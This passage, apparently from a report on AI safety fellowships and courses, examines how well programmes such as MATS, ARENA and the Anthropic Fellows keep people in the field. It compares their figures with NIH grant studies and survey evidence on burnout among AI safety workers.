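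SPAR is part-time and remote like the camp, but it is no longer easy to get into. It expected to accept roughly a tenth of applicants for its mid-2026 round. BlueDot's 2022 course made offers to three-quarters of its applicants, and the ninth AI Safety Camp had places for more than half. A high conversion rate at SPAR would therefore partly reflect how selective it is. Kairos's count of around 80 past participants in safety jobs isn't enough to work out that rate, since 80 would be 8% of 1,000 participants but 4% of 2,000.

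Completion is easier to measure than career outcomes, and organisers can do more about it. BlueDot now records attendance at each session and breaks up groups where too few people turn up, so that nobody is left with only one discussion partner. An Australian course described in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where* took a deposit of A$150 from each participant and returned A$165 to those who attended at least 10 of the 14 sessions and finished a project. Nineteen people completed the course, and all of them answered the final survey. A deposit gives people a reason to turn up in a busy week, but it probably also puts off applicants who aren't sure they will finish, which would raise the completion rate without helping anyone to stay.

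Many people enter the field through more than one programme. A former camp participant, commenting on Arb's assessment, described leaving a job and spending four months on a camp project. The project's mentors spent a lot of time on EleutherAI's server, so the participant did too, and also took BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals course during this time. The participant then did two rounds of MATS and a year of independent research on grants. The camp, BlueDot and MATS could each count this as a success, though each was only part of this person's route.

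## MATS and other fellowships: where alumni go

MATS admits far fewer people than the courses and camps, and spends much more on each. It reports that about 80% of its earlier alumni work in AI safety, more than twice the 36% that BlueDot found for its 2022 course. But alumni can count as working in the field while on a short grant or in another fellowship, and many MATS fellows had decided to work on AI safety before they applied.

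### A short programme with a long extension

A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and independent safety organisations. Most fellows work from an office in Berkeley or London, and a research manager helps them plan their project and keep to deadlines. The programme lasted 12 weeks in summer 2026 and 10 weeks in the autumn.

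Ten weeks is often too short to finish a piece of research. Fellows from a 2024 cohort told MATS that by then they had only just built up momentum and were far from having publishable results. MATS says about three-quarters of fellows now continue into a funded extension of six to 12 months, so a fellow may still be in the programme nine months after starting.

MATS had 2,203 applicants in summer 2026 and made offers to 126 of them (5.7%). Its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers at each step. A language model first screened out 212 people who clearly fell short. MATS then used a language model to score the rest on their research, technical and soft skills, which removed another 1,187. The remaining 804 applied to particular mentors, who chose 189. Of these, 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list.

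### How many alumni stayed

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers.

Fellows already do AI safety research during the programme, so the share still doing it later is a retention rate. Here it was measured between several months and about two years after they finished. If the 72 people who replied were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and about 85 did not reply. As in the invented example earlier, the limits below come from counting either none or all of those 85 as doing the work in question.

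| Work in 2024 | Among the 72 who replied | Lowest possible for all alumni | Highest possible for all alumni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alignment work | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Job or internship in alignment | 49% | 22% | 76% |
| Independent alignment research | 29% | 13% | 68% |

The extremes are unlikely. If half of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, the rate for all alumni would be 63%. But someone deciding whether to leave a job for MATS would care most about the second row, where the survey is consistent with any rate from about one in five to three in four.

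Some respondents were still looking for secure work. In the same survey, 39% said job recommendations would help them. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants "too stressful for me now that I've tried it".

More recently, MATS has stated that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded a still-active startup in the field. Its announcement for summer 2026 puts the figure at about 80% of alumni, without the cut-off date. The cut-off matters because fellows still on the extension would count as retained almost automatically. The announcement also doesn't explain how MATS traced people. The 80% is much better evidence than the 2024 survey if staff looked up every alumnus, but it has the same weakness if it covers only those who replied.

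### What alumni said they gained

MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It had trained about 450 people by then, so the response rate was around 27% if it contacted all of them. MATS (2026) warns that people who are doing well and still feel involved were more likely to answer, and it treats the results as an upper bound.

The published analysis of this survey contradicts itself. In the text, MATS writes that alumni mostly credited professional connections and a stronger CV, and named skills less often. In the table, skills come first with 32 people, followed by a stronger CV (30), connections (24), a reference from a mentor (21) and one-to-one support from staff (13). The table is more reliable because it gives the actual counts. It also fits the 2024 alumni survey, in which 49% of respondents said MATS had helped them in job applications by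 improving their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had helped by giving them achievements that employers recognise.

Alumni seem to value skills and credentials about equally, since the gap between 32 and 30 is negligible. A free online course can teach many of the same skills but can't easily provide a reference from a researcher who has worked with someone for three months.

The employment figures from the 2025 survey can't be used to measure retention. They cover the 106 respondents whose latest cohort was the fourth or later. Across those cohorts, 101 people are listed at AI safety organisations and 86 at frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models), so most respondents must be counted in both groups. Also, 33 of the 106 were in the summer 2025 cohort or its extension, so they had almost no time to leave the field.

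### Five months after the extension

A smaller study better shows what happens when the support ends. In 2024, 50 fellows applied for a four-month extension and MATS accepted 36. Applicants needed an endorsement from their mentor, a good research plan and their own funding, usually a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. About five months after the extension ended, MATS got answers from 18 of the 36.

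Three of the 18 (17%) were unemployed, meaning they had no paid position in a company, a university or another programme. Six were independent researchers and four were doing PhDs. Eleven (61%) worked full-time on AI safety, and another four did some work related to it.

Only 18 people answered, so sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 41% for the unemployment rate. The other half of the group could also differ from those who answered, so the number unemployed could be anywhere from three to 21 of the 36, or 8% to 58%. These results date from December 2024, and the field has hired a lot of people since.

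Near the end of the extension, almost all of the 16 fellows who answered another survey hoped to join an existing organisation. MATS later found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier AI company and did so. One person joined such a company, but not to work on safety. These fellows had spent more than six months in the programme, and about three-quarters of them had published something from it, so a lack of basic training probably does not fully explain this. Fellows worried about visas, the small number of openings, and companies that wanted three to five years of engineering experience.

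MATS said the unemployment showed that it had partly failed to prepare fellows for what comes next. It planned more career coaching, including backup plans for people whose first choice fell through. It has since lengthened the extension and now funds it in full, so fellows no longer have to find a grant mid-project, though they still need a job at the end.

### Fellows who do more than one fellowship

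For *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through 647 LinkedIn profiles of current and former participants in nine fellowships that he thought could lead straight to a job. Most of the nine focus on research in technical safety or governance, while two focus on placing people in jobs.

Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one beforehand and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards, so 13 did both.

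| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

These percentages are probably too low. Current fellows haven't had a chance to do another fellowship, and recent alumni have had little time to do one. People are also less likely to list a less selective programme on LinkedIn after getting into a more selective one.

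The profiles aren't a random sample either. Clay estimates that they cover between a third and a half of all alumni. He found 218 of the 446 people MATS had trained. A reader suggested that people who have left AI safety may stop listing a fellowship that their new employer hasn't heard of.

This matters even more for Clay's preliminary estimate that around 80% of alumni still work in AI safety. He produced it quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement about which jobs counted, and describes it as a rough indication. It matches the MATS figure, but that could be because both leave out the same people. If the profiles cover half of all alumni and 80% of them are still in the field, the overall rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If they cover a third, it could be as low as 27%.

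### Stages of a career change, or one temporary post after another

Clay was surprised that over 10% of people did another fellowship after one that should have prepared them for a job, and he thought this was inefficient. A commenter on his post disagreed, comparing fellowships to the internships that students do at several companies before they graduate. The commenter had also found that about 10% of each MATS cohort had done MATS before.

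The data give this view some support. ERA fellows often go on to another fellowship, while MATS fellows are more likely to have done one already, and the difference is too large to be chance. Among technical programmes, Clay found that MATS had the strongest links with SPAR (13 people), AI Safety Camp (nine) and ARENA (seven), all of which people usually do earlier. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* also describes moving from less selective programmes to more selective ones as normal progression. Someone moving from particle physics, for example, may need nine months of training where someone else needs three.

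People may also take another fellowship because they can't get a job. They remain in AI safety, but they have to apply again every few months, and each new programme can count them as a success. Some fellows on the 2024 MATS extension wondered whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where its alumni have gone on to work, next to permanent employers such as DeepMind. Another reader of Clay's post asked how many people repeat fellowships for the money rather than the mentoring, and whether more grants would suit them better.

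Both surely happen, but Clay's figures can't show how often, because a second fellowship looks the same on LinkedIn whatever the reason for it. Still, people who go from fellowship to fellowship can't account for most of the retention he found. His 80% comes to about 518 people. Even if all 72 people who did a later fellowship were still on one, they would make up only 14% of that group.

Alumni may do more temporary work than Clay's count of repeat fellowships shows, because it leaves out the MATS extension and independent research on a grant. The extension may be one reason why so few MATS fellows do another fellowship afterwards. Independent research on a grant occupied 29% of respondents in the 2024 survey and a third of those in the follow-up. Some independent researchers prefer the freedom, and a few go on to found organisations. To show whether alumni have settled in the field, a fellowship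 could report how many have a contract of at least a year, two years after they finish.

It would also help to know what people do after a second fellowship. If most have a job within a year, the second fellowship was probably part of their training. If many go on to a third or leave the field, it probably just postponed the problem. Clay's dataset already includes career histories, and he has offered to share it with researchers.

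### The Anthropic Fellows programme

Anthropic's programme lasts four months and pairs fellows with the company's researchers. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 65% have published work from their fellowship, according to Anthropic. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time.

Anthropic has published several other figures that are easy to confuse with this one. In one job advertisement, it said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer, and in another it gave a range of 25–50%. The range may reflect differences between cohorts. Not every offer leads to a hire, because some people turn offers down. Anthropic says it has also helped many fellows into safety work elsewhere but gives no number.

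A fellowship inside a company also works as a long job trial. Anthropic selects people it might want to employ, watches them work for four months and then decides whether to make an offer. It doesn't guarantee one, but tells applicants that doing well may show they would suit a full-time role. The 35% therefore depends on how many people the company wants to hire as well as on what the fellows learned, and a hiring freeze would sharply reduce it even if the mentoring stayed just as good.

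This is still encouraging for someone who wants to work at a frontier AI company, particularly compared with the MATS follow-up from 2024. However, the two groups faced different job markets, and the MATS group was tiny.

### ARENA and the offers people already had

ARENA, a five-week bootcamp in London, is almost as selective as the fellowships. Its May–June 2026 course received 571 applications. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished.

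ARENA reports that on the last day of its course, six of the 26 participants had a full-time AI safety job due to start within four months. All six had their offers before the course began, so the jobs were not a result of it. Another six participants were in a hiring process, eight were applying for jobs, five planned to apply and one had other plans. Eight of the 26 had come to the course from AI safety work or another safety programme.

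ARENA is open about the timing of the offers. It credits the course with two of the six hiring processes and calls these "counterfactual placements", although a hiring process may not lead to a job. ARENA reports that at the end of the previous course, held in January and February, four of the 29 participants were in a hiring process, one of them because of ARENA, and 24 were applying or planned to. No participant had a confirmed full-time job to go to, yet the group rated their enjoyment at 9.7 out of 10, compared with 8.8 on the course where six people had one.

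A survey on the last day comes too early to measure careers, but it can measure confidence and plans. In 2026, the second group's confidence that AI safety was right for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. Participants thought that learning the material alone would have taken them nearly ten weeks. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all, which suggests that some people would never have finished on their own.

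After its autumn 2024 course, ARENA reported that four of 33 participants had full-time safety jobs and 24 were applying or planned to. More than two years have passed, so ARENA could now check how many of those 24 got jobs.

### Why 80% doesn't show that a fellowship works

A programme can have very high retention without changing anyone's career. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people apply for 100 places. Strongly committed applicants make up 200 of them, and 90% of this group will end up in AI safety whatever happens. The other 1,800 are less sure, and 20% of them will end up there regardless. Suppose also that the programme is good at spotting commitment, so it admits 85 committed applicants and 15 less sure ones, but that it teaches them nothing.

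A fellowship can have a high retention rate without affecting whether anyone works in AI safety. If about 80 of a programme's 100 fellows would have worked in the field anyway, compared with 24% of the applicants it rejected, the programme could truthfully advertise an 80% retention rate and a large advantage over rejected applicants. A more selective programme with no effect would report even better figures.

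MATS selects for things that predict staying. Its reviewers have scored applicants on their motivation to work on AI safety, and people with a reference from an AI safety organisation were more likely to get through. About 26% of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* Some had already done MATS, but most had presumably been rejected and were still trying. Mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. People who reapply after a rejection might well have entered the field without MATS.

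MATS can speed up a career or improve someone's research without changing whether they stay in the field, and Kidd claims this as its main benefit. In the 2024 survey, 78% of alumni thought that one of their publications possibly or probably wouldn't have existed without MATS. "Possibly" covers almost anything, but some answers were more specific. The founders of Timaeus, a research organisation, thought that something like their research programme would have existed anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that his organisation almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. MATS quotes him in its advertising, but one such case could be worth more than a few percentage points of retention.

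One alumnus said that MATS had left them feeling that they didn't belong in the AI safety community and had reduced their involvement. Another probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS and wasn't sure that this was a good thing. Counting only the people who stayed would miss the first case and treat the second as a success.

To measure its effect on careers, MATS would need to know what similar people did without it. Its selection process makes this easier because it can't predict very accurately who will do well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application data explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but had no relationship with mentors' later ratings. These links would probably look stronger if mentors could also rate rejected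 applicants, since the data leaves out weak applicants. But MATS regards fine distinctions among the best applicants as largely guesswork.

Whether an applicant gets an offer or a place on the waiting list is therefore partly luck, so the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list would make a good comparison group. Researchers have studied similar near misses in scientific training. MATS would have to find out what everyone in both groups went on to do, and count people by their original result even if they later took a place that came free. If 80% of those with offers and 65% of those on the waiting list ended up in AI safety, a single cohort would give MATS only slightly better than an even chance of detecting the difference. Three cohorts of the same size would raise that chance to about 95%, and MATS now runs three a year.

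## Scientific training: comparing those who just got in with those who just missed

Where reviewers score every applicant and admit those above a fixed line, researchers can compare people just above the line with those just below. If the line is 70 points out of 100, someone with 71 is probably much like someone with 69, and a slightly kinder reviewer could have changed which of them got in. With several hundred people on each side, a large difference between the two groups' later careers probably comes from getting a place. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity* design.

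The method fails if a panel can lift its favourites over the cutoff, say by raising their scores from 69 to 71, because the people just above and just below it are then no longer alike. It also measures the effect only for applicants near the cutoff, so it can't show how a place affects an outstanding applicant.

Some people above the line turn their place down, and some below it get in from a waiting list. In an invented example, 90% of those just above the line join and 20% of those just below do. Two years later, 70% of the upper group and 63% of the lower group work in the field. The seven-point difference comes from only 70 more people joining per 100, so the effect of joining is 7 ÷ 0.7, or 10 percentage points. The Wikipedia trials use the same division to estimate the effect of participation.

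Much of the best evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, which has kept records of both the applicants it funded and those it turned down.

### A grant missed by a few points

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied scientists who applied between 1990 and 2005 for an R01, the NIH grant that usually marks the start of an independent research career. An R01 averaged $1.3 million over five years. All the scientists had first applied to the NIH within the previous three years. The paper mainly compared 561 people who narrowly won with 623 who narrowly missed. The two groups did not differ detectably on any of ten characteristics, including earlier papers, citations and years of experience.

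One narrow rejection drove a substantial number of people out of the NIH system. A year later, the share still active in it was 11.2 percentage points lower among those who had just missed than among those who had just got in. A near miss raised the chance of leaving the system for good over the next ten years by an estimated 12.6 points (regression discontinuity). Scientists can leave the NIH system and continue with other funding, but the findings held when the researchers counted anyone still publishing as active. These applicants already had years of training and good research records, so it's surprising that one decision mattered so much.

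The near-miss scientists who stayed published about as many papers as the winners who stayed, but a larger share of their papers were highly cited. In the first five years, 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. A similar gap remained in the next five years. The near-miss group achieved this despite receiving an average of $270,000 less NIH money per person in the first five years.

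Wang and colleagues tested in two ways whether the near-miss group did better because rejection had removed its weaker scientists. They first compared the earlier records of the people who stayed in each group and found no difference. They then deleted winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people, choosing winners who had gone on to publish many papers but few highly cited ones. If 80 of 100 winners and 68 of 100 near-miss applicants had stayed, for example, they would have deleted the 12 winners who did most to lower the group's average. The near-miss group still came out ahead, even though real rejections are very unlikely to remove weaker scientists that precisely.

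So dropout alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The researchers also looked at whether near-miss scientists had found better collaborators, changed institution or moved into new topics, but none of these explained it. They suggest that some people worked harder or learned from the failure, but they can't confirm this with their data.

The evidence that rejection made people leave is stronger than the evidence that it improved those who stayed. The estimated effect on the chance of publishing a highly cited paper is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.041), and the effect on the number of such papers per person is not significant (p = 0.098).

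The results also do not mean that a funder gains by rejecting people. In the earlier example, where 80 winners and 68 near-miss applicants stayed, suppose that each person publishes 20 papers. At the rates for the first five years, the winners produce about 213 highly cited papers and the near-miss group about 219. The near-miss group's better work roughly makes up for the extra people who left, but the field has 12 fewer researchers. Wang and colleagues warn against deliberately putting obstacles in young scientists' way.

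*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) followed authors at ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine learning conferences, and found that those who stopped publishing there were mostly junior people with less output and fewer citations. That finding covers everyone who left, for whatever reason, while the NIH comparison isolates the people who left because of a rejection. A fellowship that turns away borderline applicants should worry about those who leave because of the rejection, since its reviewers could hardly tell them from the people it admitted.

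### Postdoctoral grants

A postdoctoral grant is closer to a fellowship than an R01 is, because it pays for training under a senior scientist after a doctorate. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, used all applications for these NIH grants from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. Getting a grant led to about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of 20%. (The article has a published corrigendum, which anyone relying on the exact figures should check.)

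Ordinary regression and the cut-off method gave about the same answer. This is mildly reassuring for programmes that can't use a cut-off, although the two methods may have agreed only because the NIH had unusually good information about its applicants. The result is also about how much people published, which a grant could increase without keeping anyone in research who would otherwise have left.

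*The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* comes closer to measuring who stays. It covers people who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. A fellowship raised the chance of winning any later NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and of winning an R01 by 4.6 to 6.1 points. So for every 100 fellowships, about five more people went on to run their own research.

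That is about the same size as the effect Holton and Yagudin estimated for AI Safety Camp, where they thought 5–10% of participants became researchers because of the camp. The comparison is a reason to suspect that their estimate is too high, since it would be odd if three months of part-time work did as much for people's careers as a postdoctoral fellowship. The effects could still be similar, because the camp takes people at an earlier stage, when their plans are easier to change, and because becoming an AI safety researcher is easier than winning an R01.

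### Two or three years at the NIH

The largest effects come from a programme that trained doctors to do research. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) studies the NIH's Associate Training Program, which brought recent medical graduates to its campus in Bethesda, Maryland, usually for two years, sometimes three. During the Vietnam War, a place also counted as military service, so many doctors with little interest in research applied to avoid the draft.

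The study covers 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975 and reached the interview stage. Of these, 1,929 attended and 1,146 did not. No scores survive, so the researchers couldn't compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff. Instead they used each man's medical school, publications, honours and planned hospital to estimate his chance of selection, and weighted the data by that estimate. An attendee with an estimated 25% chance counts four times, to stand in for similar applicants who didn't attend. After weighting, the two groups look alike on everything the researchers recorded.

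In the raw data, 69% of attendees and 46% of the others took a research job after training. After adjustment, the effect was 17 percentage points, and it was similar for the last job of their careers. The paper's summary describes attendees as "twice as likely" to choose research, but this is true of the odds, not the probability. Attendees also published about 68% more papers over their careers, after adjustment.

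Much of this must come from what the men learned or whom they met at the NIH, because attendees spent only about six months longer in training overall than the other applicants. Many of those who missed out trained in research elsewhere, so the comparison is between the NIH and the next best option, which for some men was quite good.

The comparison is weakest at the interview, because the weighting can't correct for any talent for research that interviewers noticed but that didn't show on paper. In reply, Azoulay and colleagues cite people who helped choose the associates, who recalled that it was extremely hard to tell who would become a scientist. They also cite Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize and thought he got his place partly because his interviewer's wife, a poet, wanted her husband's colleagues to talk about books. Finally, the effect on publications was at least as large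 among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, whose promise would have been hardest to see.

These are good arguments, but adjusting for the recorded differences had already cut the estimated effects on output by a quarter to a half. Some further difference in talent or motivation probably remains, which would make the true effect on research careers somewhat smaller than 17 points, though only a very large difference could explain the whole effect.

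Men who stayed for three years did better than those who stayed for two. Compared with applicants who didn't attend, the three-year group published 106% more papers and were 23 percentage points more likely to take a research job. The two-year group published 49% more papers and were 15 points more likely to take a research job. The extra year of training may explain the difference, but by the end of two years supervisors knew who was good at research, and they presumably encouraged those people to stay. The same problem would affect any comparison between MATS fellows who continue into the extension and those who don't.

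The effect on publications was smaller for men who applied near the end of the period. Azoulay and colleagues think this is most likely because good research training had become easier to find elsewhere. AI safety has gone through a similar change. Applicants rejected by MATS in 2026 have many other programmes to try, whereas there were few in 2022. Each fellowship may therefore make less difference to careers than it used to, even if its training has improved.

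### How many scientists stop publishing

Many people leave science even after a good start. In *Quantifying attrition in science*, Kwiek and Szymula (2024) followed 142,776 scientists from 38 mostly rich countries who published their first paper in 2000, and 232,843 who did so in 2010. They counted someone as having left in the year after their last paper. The table gives the share still publishing.

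| Years since starting | Women, 2000 | Men, 2000 | Women, 2010 | Men, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67.7% | 71.3% | 63.3% | 63.8% |
| 9 | 51.5% | 56.7% | 41.4% | 42.4% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 54.0% | – | – |
| 19 | 29.4% | 33.6% | – | – |

Of all the men and women who started in 2000, 30% had stopped within five years and 48% within ten. Those who started in 2010 left faster. After nine years, 58% of them had stopped, compared with 45% of the 2000 group. The gap between men's and women's rates of leaving had almost closed in the 2010 group.

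The yearly risk of leaving was highest early on. In the 2000 group, about 8% of those still publishing stopped in the third year, compared with about 5% in the tenth. The group lost 48% of its original members in the first ten years and about 20% between the tenth and nineteenth.

Someone who stops publishing may still be doing research at a company that keeps its results private, or may have moved into teaching. But Kwiek and Szymula included only people with at least two papers. Their figures leave out everyone who published once and gave up, so the true loss among people who try research is higher.

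MATS's retention rate looks fairly ordinary compared with that of scientists. About 81% of the scientists who started in 2000 were still publishing three years later, and MATS reports that 80% of its alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security. The measures differ, since AI safety researchers can stay in the field without publishing and scientists can keep publishing after changing fields. But a new field that kept 80% of its trainees for a few years and half for ten years would be doing about as well as established sciences did.

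### What is different about AI safety fellowships

The NIH associates trained for at least two years, about ten times as long as a MATS cohort. Even a MATS fellow who takes the longest extension trains for little more than a year. If the benefits of training build up over time, a ten-week programme will probably have smaller effects than the Associate Training Program did.

The two programmes also attracted different people. The draft led doctors to apply who would otherwise have gone straight into medical practice, so the training could change many careers. AI safety fellowships mostly attract people who already want to work in the field, so a place is less likely to change whether they stay.

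An R01 pays for several years of a scientist's research, so missing one can close a laboratory. A ten-week place at MATS is worth about $30,000 in living and computing costs, so missing it is a much smaller loss. That suggests a fellowship rejection should drive out fewer people than an R01 rejection. But R01 applicants had usually spent a decade or more getting into science, while a software engineer who has just become interested in AI safety can quickly return to a well-paid job.

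The doctors also had jobs to go to after their training. US medical schools more than doubled their faculty between 1975 and 2005, while the associates were building their careers, and 8% of attendees took their first job as staff scientists at the NIH. An equally good programme in a field with few permanent posts would show a smaller effect, because some of the people it trained would have to leave the field for lack of a job.

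### How a fellowship could run the comparison

A fellowship that ranks its applicants already has most of what it needs to compare those who just got in with those who just missed. Before making offers, the organisers should save every applicant's final score, the cutoff score and a written definition of success, such as doing paid AI safety work two years after the decision. Choosing the definition later would let them pick whichever measure made the programme look best.

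Where mentors choose their own fellows, each mentor has a separate cutoff. The organisers can record how many places above or below that cutoff each applicant ranked, then combine the results across mentors. They should also check that applicants just above and just below the cutoff had similar experience when they applied, and that scores don't cluster suspiciously just above it.

Two years later, someone who doesn't know the original decisions should look up everyone in both groups. Azoulay and colleagues traced their applicants about four decades later through search engines, LinkedIn, medical licences and other public records, and found all but 13. People who leave AI safety may be harder to find than doctors, but a search would still miss far fewer than a survey with a 46% response rate.

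The organisers should also record which rejected applicants got into another fellowship. If most did, a small difference would mean that this programme adds little to what the others offer, but not that fellowships in general make no difference.

The main difficulty is getting enough people. Suppose 80% of those just above the line stay in the field. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the R01 study's 12.6 percentage points, a fellowship would need about 190 people on each side. With 30 on each side per cohort and three cohorts a year, that would take just over two years of admissions. An effect of six points, similar to that of the NIH postdoctoral fellowships, would need about 770 people on each side and more than eight years. Several fellowships could get an answer much sooner by agreeing on one definition of success and pooling their results.

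A lottery would make the comparison simpler. If reviewers can't separate the last 40 applicants for 20 places, the organisers could draw names, and nobody would have to assume that the scores near the cutoff were close to arbitrary. The fellowship would lose little if its finest distinctions are mostly guesswork, as MATS believes its own are. Some applicants would dislike missing out in a draw, but they might find it less discouraging than being told they weren't good enough.

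## Burnout and insecure posts among people already in AI safety

Training a newcomer as a researcher through a fellowship does the field little good if they burn out a year later. No organisation seems to publish a yearly attrition rate for AI safety, so it's hard to say how often people burn out and leave. The most useful recent evidence is a survey of how people in AI safety and related causes are coping. The figures on departures are older and cover the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many early AI safety workers came from that community.

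### A survey of people in high-stakes work

Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement website ClearerThinking, surveyed people working on existential risk (threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects), AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes. *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026) gives results from about 80 respondents. Of these, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, 59% reported burnout, 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% thought psychological problems did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness. The median respondent ticked six problems on a list, but few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

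Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that each question got between 60 and 110 answers, mostly from people aged 25 to 45 with less than ten years in their field. If 80 people answered the burnout question, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 70%. People chose whether to take part, and those who are struggling have more reason to answer questions about it. But anyone who had already burned out and left was unlikely to be asked. There are no separate figures for AI safety, where the rates could be higher or lower.

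The 59% figure covers any experience of burnout, from lost motivation to being too stressed to function, which is broader than the usual definition. The 45% figure combines people who thought about working four days a week with people who thought about quitting, so it is a poor guide to how many will leave. Tidelift's surveys of open source maintainers have a similar problem.

A list of problems also can't show whether the work is bad for people overall, because someone could tick six problems and still find that the work had improved their mental health. A couple of respondents complained that they had no way to report an improvement. In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism community that asked about the overall effect of its ideas and people, 37% said their mental health had improved, 14% said it had got worse and 39% saw no change. The most involved members were more likely than others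 to report an improvement, and also more likely to report harm.

### When rest feels unjustified

One explanation for these problems is that people who believe lives depend on their work can't justify stopping. A respondent to Greenberg's survey wrote that because the need is unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough". Rodriguez also spoke to therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risk. They described patients who feel they are in a constant low-level emergency and compulsively check the news, and others who work frantically until they collapse. A senior programme manager in AI safety thought this could explain why people burn out without working especially long hours.

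The survey fits this explanation better if the main cause is guilt rather than dread of extinction. If it were dread, fear of death and hopelessness should be among the most common problems, but they were among the least common, at 22% and 29%, while 56% reported guilt. Animal welfare workers would pull down the figure for fear of death, since their work has little to do with their own death. Quitting an AI safety job also won't make people less afraid of AI, though it may relieve their guilt about taking a weekend off. Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem.

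Guilt can also come from wanting to impress others, not just from the stakes. Rodriguez admitted that she partly wants people to admire her for working hard, and Greenberg thinks some people compete over who can push themselves furthest. An organisation can help by not praising people for answering messages at midnight.

There are also signs of strain in government. 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), cites a September 2026 Financial Times report that several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had taken leave because of psychological difficulties. Government staff presumably have steadier posts than research fellows, so this slightly supports the idea that the subject itself is hard on people. But we can't tell from "several" whether the rate is unusual, because every large employer has some staff on leave for their mental health.

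### Short posts and weak management

The other explanation is that AI safety has the problems of any competitive profession with too few secure jobs. Someone on a ten-week placement has to start looking for the next post almost at once. Kidd said in 2024 that 63% of past MATS fellows had applied for money to do independent research straight after the programme, and described such people as effectively self-employed. Others go on to a second fellowship. People who have to prove themselves every few months, and risk rejection each time, have good reason to feel like impostors and to work at weekends.

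Management may matter just as much. In August 2026, someone who had spent the summer as a resident at Constellation, where staff from many AI safety organisations work, published an essay about what happens to people after they enter the field. Several residents had been surprised by senior colleagues who communicated badly, left expectations unclear and forgot anything that wasn't urgent. Some of these colleagues were excellent in a crisis, and the essay suggests that a field preoccupied with emergencies may reward this and neglect ordinary follow-up. Unclear expectations can leave a junior researcher spending a week guessing what a manager wants, which wastes the week and probably causes worry throughout.

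One resident in the essay arrived well connected and almost certain of making a career in AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional path. Workload didn't seem to be the whole reason. People in the field in the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, houses and parties, so this resident could still be discussing AI long after work. The essay's author concedes that the residency was intense, and planned to interview people in the field, and where possible their relatives and old friends, about how the work had affected those relationships. The author would worry less if the first ten interviews suggested that the relationships were mostly fine.

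### The comparison with young academics

Zsolt Kelly-Bene tried to separate the two explanations by comparing Greenberg's results with surveys of early-career academics, which he found with the help of an AI model. Academics also work long hours in insecure posts, but few think their research will decide whether humanity survives.

| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Nearest figure for early-career academics |
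|---|---|---|
| Switching off | 68% had difficulty | 78% of 6,320 PhD students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian PhD students often had such thoughts |
| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Low mood | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression |
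| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Thoughts of leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of 7,600 postdocs had considered leaving over their mental health |

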